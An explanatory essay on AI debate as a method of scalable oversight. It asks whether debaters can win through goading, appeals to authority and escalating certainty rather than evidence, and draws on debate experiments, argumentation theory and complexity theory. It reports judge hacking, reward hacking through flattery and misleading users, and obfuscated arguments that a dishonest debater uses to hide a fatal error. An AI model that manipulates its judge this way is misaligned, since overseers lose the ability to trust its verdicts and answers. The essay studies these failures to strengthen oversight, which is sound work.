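# Can AI debate resist rhetorical escalation between the debaters?

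## How AI debate works and what rhetorical escalation means

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict to check a single answer or as a reward for training the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a judge who could not have found the answer alone could still tell which side had the better argument.

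For AI debate to work, winning has to depend on evidence, but human debaters can also win by getting louder and more certain, invoking experts, or provoking their opponents into saying something foolish. Language models, the AI systems that would do the debating, learned to write from human text and may have picked up these tactics. A judge who falls for the tactics would reward the models for using them.

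### Why people may be unable to check the answer

Much of today's AI training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much they demand of the person giving the feedback. In the easiest tasks, the person can show the system what to do, such as how a robot should pick up a block. In harder ones, such as making the robot do a backflip, the person may not be able to demonstrate the task but can recognize a good result. In the hardest, the person can neither produce an answer nor reliably judge one, because the flaws are too subtle to spot even when the system explains itself. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a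 big report on public policy or scientific experiments. A rater who does not understand the science can't tell whether a new draft is better than the last.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful without necessarily making them truthful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that tend to earn undeserved reward (RLAIF is the same kind of training with an AI model as the rater). When the reward comes from a judge, a model can win verdicts by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right, which researchers call judge hacking. People are vulnerable to this because they rely on prior beliefs and intuitions,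 a weakness that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) puts at the root of the problem.

Debate adds a second system, as capable as the first, with an incentive to find any flaw in the first system's argument and show it to the judge. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not claim to have proved this for human judges, and they write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

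### One debate from question to reward

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question and each give an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge at first leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no statement that could still change the judge's mind and resigns, or until the turns run out. The judge then picks the winner by following a simple instruction, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

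Alice cannot drop Alaska halfway through the debate and propose Hawaii instead. Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, so she loses if she switches. This rule confines the debate to one line of argument, so a short exchange can stand in for the enormous tree of arguments the debaters could have made. It also means that refuting a single point is enough to win, whereas competitive debate among people penalises a side for leaving any point unanswered.

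The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a training plan in which two systems debate, a human judges, and the developers reward the systems based on the verdict. Over many rounds, the systems learn to do whatever wins. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdicts and judge most debates. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

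A verdict can also carry more information than a name. Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters as stand-ins for capable AI, had the judge state a probability for each of two answers at the start and again after every round. The question concerned a short story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each speech ran to at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation, highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge chose when to stop, and earned a score of

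log₂ p − 0.05 t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who continues three times and finishes at 80 per cent on the correct answer scores −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability on their own answer, here −0.32 for the truthful one and −2.32 for the other. On average the judge does best by reporting an honest probability, and the small charge per round keeps the judge from letting the debaters quote the entire story.

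### Who picks the side, and who objects

In that experiment the researchers assigned the sides at random. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did the same in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (large language models), where the AI debaters argued for three rounds by default. Assigning sides guarantees that one debater is right and the other wrong, which lets researchers count how often the truth wins. An audience member at another talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, objected that people looking for the truth rarely make anyone defend a claim they disbelieve, and pointed to scientific peer review. The speaker answered that we can usually assume people believe what they want to argue for, but that nobody should assume this of a language model. A criminal trial is a better comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

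The 2018 proposal let the debaters choose their sides, and both could argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues considered this a safety feature because neither debater is assigned to fool the judge. In "open debate", which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, only one debater chooses its side. It argues for the answer it would have given on its own, and the other debater has to oppose that answer.

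Most real questions do not come with two candidate answers, and a proposer and a critic suit those questions better. The proposer gives an answer and the critic assesses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic may agree or disagree, must stick with its choice, and can win or lose either way. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues set the critic against the proposer. A weaker judge model voted eight times on each answer. The proposer received the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic received 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One of their two prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, but the reward was the same under both prompts, so a critic facing a correct solution still earned more if it persuaded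 the judge to reject that solution.

To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a deliberately bad case of RLHF, with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would get as much text per round as in a debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues admitted that such a consultant is probably an easy baseline to beat, and they added open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses double consultancy, in which two experts write independently and the judge reads both. Double consultancy is useful for studying rhetoric because the judge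 reads two advocates who can't provoke each other, as neither sees what the other writes.

The timing of turns matters for the same reason. When debaters speak in sequence, the second can respond immediately to the first, but when they speak simultaneously, each sees only the earlier rounds and can't respond to a taunt until the next one. If the debate ends after simultaneous opening statements, the debaters can't goad each other because neither sees the other's statement before writing their own.

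"Multi-agent debate" is a different technique with a similar name. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question separately, showed each copy the others' answers, and told it to write an updated response. After a few rounds the copies usually settled on one answer. This method has no judge or winner, and its purpose is to get a better answer from the group. The term now also covers methods with a judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 papers and found that a designated model makes the final decision in about 39 per cent of the approaches. Since both techniques can have a judge, the distinguishing feature of debate as oversight is that the judge has to supervise debaters who know more or can do more than the judge.

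### Three moves and the number 2047

Suppose a debater claims that 2047 is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and 2047 divides it. The claim looks plausible, since 2047 is odd and no prime up to 19 goes into it. The opponent answers that 23 × 89 = 2047. Anyone can check this on paper (23 × 90 is 2070, and taking away 23 leaves 2047), and the claim is dead. The first debater, though, may still have turns left, and can spend them in ways that leave the multiplication alone:

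- Goading, a move meant to provoke a reaction instead of an answer: "Did you need a calculator for that, or did someone help you?"
- An appeal to authority, which rests the claim on who is said to hold it: "Every serious number theorist counts 2047 among the primes."
- Rhetorical escalation, in which successive turns grow more certain, hostile or emphatic without adding evidence: "2047 is prime", then "2047 is undeniably prime", then "only a fraud would deny it".

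None of these is simply a matter of tone. An appeal to authority can be sound. A debater who cites a printed table of primes, which lists none between 2039 and 2053, is naming a source that the judge can check. Strong language is not always escalation either. An opponent who multiplies the factors and then calls the matter settled is justified in being certain, and a message that contains the factors is still an answer even if it is rude.

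A debater who has plainly lost on the evidence still has a motive to try such tactics. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight that lowers their expected score but raises their chance of a lucky win, because only winning counts. An all-or-nothing verdict creates the same incentive in debate. They suggest using a graded score instead, which would discourage moves that occasionally win but make the average outcome worse.

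The gamble fails with 2047 if the judge does the multiplication. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate that the judge can't check this way, over a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. If Bob is right, his reply settles the dispute just as 23 × 89 does for 2047, but the judge can't tell whether "follows trivially" describes a short proof or is a bluff. A confident voice or a famous name can then sway the judge, who has little else to go on.

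Debaters are meant to resolve a dispute by continuing until it comes down to a step small enough for the judge to check. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that "the left adjoint of this functor is unique" follows from "left adjoints are unique". Reaching that step takes turns and patience, and a debater can use up both with insults. The researchers who described this procedure expected their description to leave readers uneasy.

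A checkable reply protects a judge only if the judge checks it. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat a critic's objection as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony to summarise, and they found both kinds among AI models. A judge of the second kind would record that one side calls 2047 prime and the other says it has factors, giving the multiplication about as much weight as the unnamed number theorists.

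### The judge gives way, or the opponent does

Rhetoric can spoil a verdict when the judge sides with the more forceful speaker, even though the truthful debater has presented the necessary evidence. The judge's prior beliefs make this more likely. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, because people tend to rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion. They also see a risk in the rule that one refutation is enough. If one debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and the other shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the emotional point.

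Escalation can also spoil a verdict by affecting the opponent, even when the judge does nothing wrong. The opponent who has found 23 × 89 might read that every serious number theorist disagrees, then apologise and withdraw it. Or the opponent might answer the taunt about the calculator and never present the factors. Word limits make this second failure more likely. Kenton and colleagues tried limits as low as 50 words on critiques in their 2026 work, and at that length a sentence of self-defence can leave no room for the counterexample.

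A false concession does more damage than silence, because the judge in a debate takes as settled any claim that both sides accept. This is how the judge can follow the functor argument without knowing the terms. But if the opponent wrongly agrees that 2047 is prime, a judge who follows the procedure will accept that too. Language models may be prone to such concessions. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of their training, and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Those models were trying to agree, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of what debaters competing to win would do.

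The opposing debater is the main defence against manipulation of the judge. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, asked whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulative ones, called this a common worry and said we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. A debater that has lost track of the argument cannot do this. Human debaters make mistakes even without provocation, and Michael and colleagues traced 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in their debates to mistakes by the honest side, such as missing a piece of evidence. Irving and colleagues recommend matching the debaters in strength so that neither can tell lies the other cannot refute. This helps with skill but less with temperament, because two copies of one model are equally likely to back down, and the one that attacks first may gain an advantage.

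### What it would take for debate to hold up

Researchers usually measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. This requires questions whose answers they already have, and the result means little without a comparison, such as the same judge's accuracy after reading calmer debates or a consultant's argument. Accuracy can also make a careless judge look good. If 80 per cent of a proposer's answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 80 per cent accurate but has caught no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore measure the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately and average the two.

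A judge's overall accuracy can stay the same even when rhetoric changes the verdicts. Suppose a judge is right in 70 of 100 calm debates, 80 of 100 when the truthful side blusters, and 60 of 100 when the untruthful side does. Over an even mix of the two blustering cases, accuracy is still 70 per cent, although bluster helped whichever side used it. In training, both sides would therefore learn to bluster.

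What catches this is the shift of verdicts towards the rhetorical side, whether or not that side is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measure it by giving the rhetoric sometimes to the side with the correct answer and sometimes to the other. They model the chance that a reader picks side A as σ(α + βX), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. X is +1 when A has the rhetoric, −1 when B has it and 0 when neither does, α is the reader's leaning without any rhetoric, and β is the pull of the rhetoric. The shift is then

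Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

or half the difference between how often readers pick A when A has the rhetoric and how often they pick A when B has it. The same halving gives 10 percentage points for the imaginary judge above. A shift of zero would mean that the rhetoric bought nothing.

The shift can miss a collapse in accuracy. If both debaters escalate equally, the judge may end up guessing, but verdicts have no reason to move towards either side because neither is more rhetorical than the other. What the shift measures also depends on whether the opponent can respond. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged, so their figure reflects only the judge's susceptibility. If the opponent could respond, the shift would also reflect any concessions the debaters made and any points they lost track of.

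Irving and colleagues proposed a check that also works during the debate. The judge gives an opinion after each statement, and the debate is treated as failing if that opinion is still swinging at the end. The check can use the probabilities that judges report every round, as they did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. If the judge's probability that 2047 is prime goes up after a debater says "only a fraud would deny it", the rhetoric has influenced the judge, even if the final verdict is right.

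## What argumentation theory says about debates that turn into quarrels

Aristotle wrote in the *Topics*, his handbook on debating, that when people lose their tempers "their argument becomes a contest, not a discussion". The best-known modern account of how arguments turn into quarrels comes from the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton and the Dutch logician Erik Krabbe. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), they sorted conversations into six types by how the conversation starts, what each party wants and the purpose of the exchange as a whole. A move that is normal in one type can be out of order in another. The table follows the version in Walton and Macagno's *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (2007).

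| Type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Aim of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by argument |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the best for oneself | Make a deal |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Find a proof or destroy one | More knowledge and agreement |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
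| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge |
| Eristic | Conflict and antagonism | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional accommodation in the relationship |

Eristic dialogue, from the Greek word for strife, includes both quarrels and contests of cleverness. On this account, even a quarrel can be useful, because it lets people vent feelings that might otherwise lead to a physical fight. But venting doesn't help a judge decide a factual question, such as whether 2047 is prime. Aristotle describes a contest in which the questioner tries by all means to seem to affect the other party, who tries to seem unaffected. That description also fits goading fairly well.

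### Commitments and shifts

In argumentation theory, a party's commitments are the statements it has publicly accepted. *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008) explains that a speaker has to defend a commitment if challenged and can retract it only under special conditions. A commitment need not be a belief. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of an accused person who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Similarly, a debater that has to argue for an assigned answer may be committed to claims it doesn't believe.

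The types of dialogue differ in how easily a party can retract a claim. In an inquiry, the parties generally may not retract claims, because later steps build on earlier ones. A persuasion dialogue has to allow retraction, since the disagreement ends only when somebody changes position.

A speaker can also pick up a commitment by accident. Anyone who answers yes or no to "Have you stopped cheating on your taxes?" admits to having cheated. The taunt in the 2047 debate, "Did you need a calculator for that, or did someone help you?", works the same way. By choosing either option, the debater admits to needing help, and neither option addresses the factorization 23 × 89. In one of Walton's formal games, which Macagno describes, a player can avoid the commitment by openly denying the hidden assumption. The questioner then has to support the assumption to keep using it.

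A dialectical shift is a change from one type of dialogue to another during a conversation, and many shifts are useful. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton retells a standard example in which two agents deliberate about hanging a picture. They realise they need a hammer and a nail, and start negotiating over who fetches which. The negotiation helps them get the picture up. But when talks between a union and a company's management turn into a quarrel, the quarrel gets in the way of the deal and may end in a strike.

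*About Old and New Dialectic* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2007) takes from Walton's work three conditions for a legitimate shift from one type of dialogue to another. The new dialogue must serve the old one's goals, the speaker must make the change clear, and the other party must agree to it, at least implicitly. For example, two debaters meet all three conditions when they pause to settle what "prime" means.

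The agreement condition needs changing when a judge is present. Two debaters might both be content to trade insults, but the judge, who needs the answer, has not agreed to the shift. So in AI debate, a shift should count as legitimate only if it helps the judge.

### Personal attacks as hidden shifts

In Walton's 1992 account, as van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007) summarise it in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, a bad argument can look good because one party has quietly shifted from the kind of dialogue both had agreed to into another. Its next move is wrong by the standards of the old dialogue but would be acceptable in the new one, so an uncritical observer may not notice the problem. Threats, for example, are ordinary in a negotiation, but they don't give anyone a reason to think a claim is true.

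Personal attacks belong to quarrels in the same way. Walton and Macagno quote a speaker in a debate on a goods and services tax who asks why the minister doesn't apply the tax to all the lies his party told in the last election, since that would erase the deficit overnight. The joke is good but irrelevant to whether the tax is a good idea.

Some remarks about a person are more useful than that. According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, textbooks distinguish plain abuse from allegations of bias and from the complaint that the critic does the same thing. In another of Walton's examples, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. His remark gives a listener who can't check her figures a reason to be careful with them, though it doesn't show that she is wrong. Pointing out such an interest would be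 useless in AI debate, where both sides are rewarded for winning and so have the same motive to mislead.

A debater sometimes has to criticise its opponent's conduct, though. Aristotle thought it could be necessary to attack the speaker instead of the position when the speaker was being obstructive, and Krabbe and van Laar take this to include personal attacks. In AI debate, a ban on all remarks about the opponent would also stop debaters from exposing manipulation. The test should be whether the judge can check the remark. The judge can easily use the transcript to verify "My opponent has not answered the multiplication", but not "my opponent is a fraud".

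### When an appeal to authority is sound

An appeal to authority can also be a hidden shift. Walton and Macagno give the example "Do you think you know this argument better than doctor X?" The other party came to argue but is now treated as a layperson who should accept the expert's answer.

But Walton did not think that experts have no place in an argument, since people who can't examine a question themselves often have good reason to trust someone who has. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) he listed six critical questions for telling a good appeal from a bad one:

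- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the claim within the source's field?
- What exactly did the source say that supports the claim?
- Is the source honest and unbiased?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence does the source's opinion rest on?

A sound appeal gives a provisional reason to accept the claim, and the reason lapses if one of these questions has a bad answer.

In a debate that Walton adapts from Prakken, Paul tells Olga that his car is safe and cites a consumer magazine. If the magazine tests cars regularly, car safety is within its field, and if Paul can produce the issue, Olga can read what it published about this type of car. She can also find out who paid for the tests, what the testers did and whether other testers got similar results. If all of this checks out, Paul has given evidence, even though he never tested the car himself.

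"Every serious number theorist counts 2047 among the primes" is a much weaker appeal to experts. Number theory is the right field, but the debater names nobody, so the judge can't check any expert's credentials or honesty, or read what they said. The word "serious" also lets the debater dismiss any mathematician who disagrees as not serious. And the claimed consensus can't rest on a valid proof, since 23 × 89 = 2047.

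A judge who knows nothing about cars or primes may be unable to answer the six questions, but the opponent can ask the debater, and the judge can notice if the debater doesn't answer. A word limit puts the opponent at a disadvantage, though, because the debater needs only one sentence to invoke the number theorists, while the opponent may need a paragraph to ask who they are.

### Which type of dialogue AI debate is

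AI debate resembles a persuasion dialogue, in that two parties disagree about a claim and argue over it. The debaters' incentives are opposed, but Prakken also treats persuasion between two parties as a zero-sum game. A more serious difference is that the debaters' sides are fixed. Walton defines rational persuasion as getting someone to accept a claim through a valid argument from premises they already accept. Anyone who receives such an argument has to accept the claim or argue further against it. A debater with an assigned side loses if it accepts the claim, and some experimenters tell their debaters never to concede, which leaves only the judge to persuade.

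Walton and Krabbe classified debate as a mixture of persuasion and eristic dialogue in which both sides try to influence a third party. Debate permits direct attacks, but unlike a quarrel it has rules. These vary in strictness. For example, a university debate forbids some personal attacks that a political debate allows. In *Meeting in the House of Callias*, Krabbe (2001) writes that the audience itself makes the exchange more rhetorical. He says a dialogue moves towards debate when people outside the participants' circle, with its shared way of arguing, begin to influence it.

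A trial is an even closer match to AI debate. Walton counts trials as persuasion dialogues, but Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, disagrees. The parties to a persuasion dialogue control how it ends, because nobody can force them to admit they are wrong. In court the judge decides, so each side has to persuade the judge rather than the other side. In Prakken's model, the parties argue in one phase and the judge decides in another, based on what they put forward.

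His judge also makes rulings before the final decision. In an invented dispute over 500 euros, the judge orders the plaintiff to prove that a signature is genuine and later refuses to admit a lab report because it arrived too late. The judge in Irving and colleagues' vacation debate only picks a winner, but a judge doesn't need to be an expert to rule that a debater has failed to answer a question.

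AI debate is best described as a kind of trial whose parties have the incentives of a quarrel. A party to an eristic dialogue wants to win in the eyes of onlookers, and AI debaters are rewarded for exactly that. But a quarrel also starts from antagonism and, if it goes well, ends with a new understanding between the parties, whereas two copies of a language model have no grudge to air or relationship to repair.

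Krabbe distinguishes the goal of an activity from the aims of the people taking part, so such a trial could be a search for the truth even if neither debater is looking for it. Krabbe and van Laar add that competition can be a means to a shared goal. Aristotle described an early precedent, which he called examination. A layperson questions a supposed expert to find out whether the expertise is real, and needs no knowledge of the subject to do it. In AI debate, a second expert asks the questions instead. But a skilled arguer could use the same format to trip up a genuine expert and so appear to be the greater expert.

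Walton and Macagno hold that an exchange succeeds only if both participants agree on its goal. Aristotle made a similar point about contestants, who have no common aim because only one of them can win. This requirement seems too strict as a general rule, since a trial can find the truth even if the defence lawyer doesn't want it to. Designers can likewise give a debate a purpose that the debaters lack, but that purpose will have no effect unless the rules and rewards make it easier to win with true claims than with false ones.

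### An objection to the six types

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser, of the University of Amsterdam, think the typology confuses how people argue with how they should. Walton and Krabbe present the types as ideals for judging arguments, "not meant to be descriptive". Yet they also describe everyday conversations as mixtures of the types, and Walton illustrates shifts with a study of students who could tell from a change in speaking style that a classroom discussion had become a chat. It isn't clear why anyone should obey a type's rules if the type is only a set of habits, and if it is a standard, Walton needs to explain where the standard comes from.

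They also doubt that shifts explain much. If a threat is out of place in a persuasion dialogue, it seems enough to say so. Explaining fallacies as shifts even gives offenders an excuse, since a debater accused of a fallacy can reply that it was merely proposing a different kind of conversation.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's alternative has a single ideal, the critical discussion, which sets out rules for how two parties can settle a difference of opinion on its merits. For instance, anyone who makes a claim has to defend it when asked. The rules are the same everywhere, but the criteria for applying them vary. A lawyer in court, for example, can appeal to a legal code in a way that a politician in a debate can't. They accept that people who argue want to win as well as to be reasonable, and they call the attempt to do both at once strategic manoeuvring. It is legitimate until the wish to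 win leads someone to break a rule of critical discussion, and then it becomes a fallacy.

Krabbe and van Laar accept the distinction between habits and standards but keep the six types. They treat the types as activities that an observer can recognise, and propose a separate set of norms for each. The evaluator chooses which set to apply. In his later chapter, Walton again calls the types normative models and says they need not match real conversations exactly.

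In *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014), 286 American students rated how far they tried to do what each type of dialogue involves when they argued. Persuasion scored highest, at 82 out of 100, and eristic dialogue scored lowest. But the researchers point out that this is also roughly how people rank the types by respectability, so the students may have been describing how they would like to argue.

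The Amsterdam approach is easier to apply to AI debate than Walton's. Debaters rewarded for winning manoeuvre constantly and escalation is gradual, so it would be hard to say whether the quarrel over 2047 began with "undeniably prime" or with "only a fraud would deny it". But neither statement defends the claim against 23 × 89, so both break the rule that a debater has to defend a claim when challenged. Walton's account still helps explain why a judge might miss the violation, because such remarks are common in quarrels and nobody has announced that the debate is over.

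### Debates with formal rules

Computer scientists have turned persuasion dialogue into a game with exact rules. Prakken's review of these systems describes a small set of moves. Each player has a commitment store, a public list of the statements the player currently stands by. Most moves change this list. In the table, φ is any statement and S is a set of reasons.

| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
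|---|---|---|
| claim φ | adds φ | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ |
| why φ | none | φ since S; retract φ |
| φ since S | adds the reasons in S, and in some systems φ | ask why about a reason, or concede it; in some systems, a counterargument |
| concede φ | adds φ | none |
| retract φ | removes φ | none |

Players can also ask for each other's opinion on a statement. In Prakken's original version of the car debate, Paul claims that his car is safe, Olga asks why, and Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but claims that the car is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers said so but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. His reply attacks the step from "the newspapers say so" to "it is so", which is how one answers a weak appeal to authority. Olga then argues instead that the car's top speed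 is very high, and Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe.

In the simplest systems, which Prakken calls pure persuasion, that retraction decides the game. The player defending the claim wins if the opponent accepts it, and the opponent wins if the defender retracts it. So Olga wins, although she never answered Paul's point about newspapers.

Under these rules there is no judge for rhetoric to sway, but it can still unsettle the opponent. Paul's retraction counts the same whether Olga has convinced him or worn him down. The rules also control the form of a move much more than its content, so a player can still put "every serious engineer says so" after "since". And a player can keep asking "why?" about each new reason, possibly forever, unless the rules restrict which premises are available. AI debate belongs in a separate category that Prakken calls conflict resolution, where someone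 can lose without giving up the claim, as when a court convicts a suspect who still protests his innocence.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) reports on 192 debates held under an adapted version of Prakken's rules. The debates were about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare; 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built on three older models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The researchers used each model alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up stored arguments. A language model labelled every sentence as one of the permitted moves and kept track of commitments. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own.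 The debate was a draw if neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student took part.

Separately, 3,234 online workers read pairs of excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. The researchers then ranked the debaters twice, once by the debate results and once by the readers' choices. For each ranking they estimated a strength θ for every debater, so that debater i beats debater j with probability

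e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The readers ranked the nine systems in the top nine places. In the ranking by debate results, the student the readers had placed 15th came first, and the student they had placed last came 10th. Of all pairs of debaters, 38 per cent are in a different order in the two rankings, compared with about half expected if the rankings were unrelated.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically, but the results support a weaker claim. All nine models finished in the top 14 of 22 by debate results, above eight of the students. Winning under these rules also doesn't necessarily mean arguing well. The researchers acknowledge that each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, so a model can avoid losing by never admitting defeat, while one that gives in easily will rank low. The political question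 also had no known correct answer, so neither ranking measures whether the better-supported side won.

Comparing versions of the same model avoids some of these problems because it removes the differences between the students and the models. For all three models, the team that could look up arguments ranked higher than the plain model with readers but lower by debate results. GPT-4o rose from third to first with readers and fell from fourth to 13th by results. The researchers give no margins of error, and a drop of two or three places, as with Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, could easily be chance. Still, the additions that made the models more persuasive to readers did not make any of the three more successful against opponents.

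## What the formal theory of debate assumes about the judge

In the formal theory of AI debate, the judge is an algorithm that reads the finished debate and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. In Prakken's games, by contrast, the players decide for themselves when they have lost. The theory belongs to computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. It makes precise the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it shows how much a weak judge could learn from two much stronger debaters. It doesn't account for rhetoric unless someone defines the judge as susceptible to it.

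### The refutation claim in symbols

Irving and colleagues write q for a yes-or-no question and H for the judge. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If Alice may add a statement x, H can also confirm any answer that comes with a proof it can check, which gives the class NP. Now let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice can be sure of winning if

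∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, some statement x makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. If her answer is false and the judge is good, no such x exists. Every statement she could make has at least one reply that defeats it, and Bob has to find only one. This formalizes the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. It depends on the judge as much as on the lie, because H determines which replies defeat a statement.

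Longer debates reach harder problems:

| Debate | Alice wins if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice speaks once | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| n turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| As many turns as a polynomial in the length of q | the same, with more turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves is one example. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem. The short proof uses a textbook result that supplies a formula like those in the table for every such problem. The debate follows that formula, with Alice choosing the statements marked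 ∃ and Bob those marked ∀.

Their example is counting primes. There are 309 primes below 2048, but suppose Alice wrongly includes 2047 and claims 310. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and she claims 172 below 1024 and 138 from 1024 up. The 138 is one too high, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the part with the false count, and after eleven splits only 2047 is left. The judge tests it, finds that it is not prime and rules for Bob. For a range up to a 300-digit number, nobody could test every candidate, but the debate would need only about a thousand splits.

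The judge has to check at every split that the two halves add up to the total, follow Bob to the half he disputes, and test one number at the end. A mistake in any of these steps can lead the judge to accept a false answer. If the judge lets 172 + 137 pass as 310, Bob has no false half to dispute. If the judge accepts 2047 as prime because every serious number theorist supposedly does, Alice's total of 310 is accepted too. The judge tests only one of the 2,048 numbers, so no other test can correct the error.

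The theorem also starts from a problem and then chooses a judge to suit it, whereas developers have to work with the people or models they have. Suppose such a judge gives some credit for confidence, and call it H′. Optimal play then settles whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H′(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1

The question of which side can persuade H′ may have a different answer from q. Better debaters make this problem worse because they are more likely to find wording that misleads H′.

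The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally, which rules out the danger that rhetoric throws them off. An optimal debater never concedes that 2047 is prime, however rude its opponent gets. So the result gives no reassurance about language models that apologise or lose track of the argument.

Irving and colleagues call the formal theory an analogy. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do in practice. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

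### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob always found the false half because the theory gives him unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions between people, whose computing power is limited. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

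A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. One of those steps must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. For 2047, the honest debater could refute the argument by multiplying 23 by 89. For RSA-2048, the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

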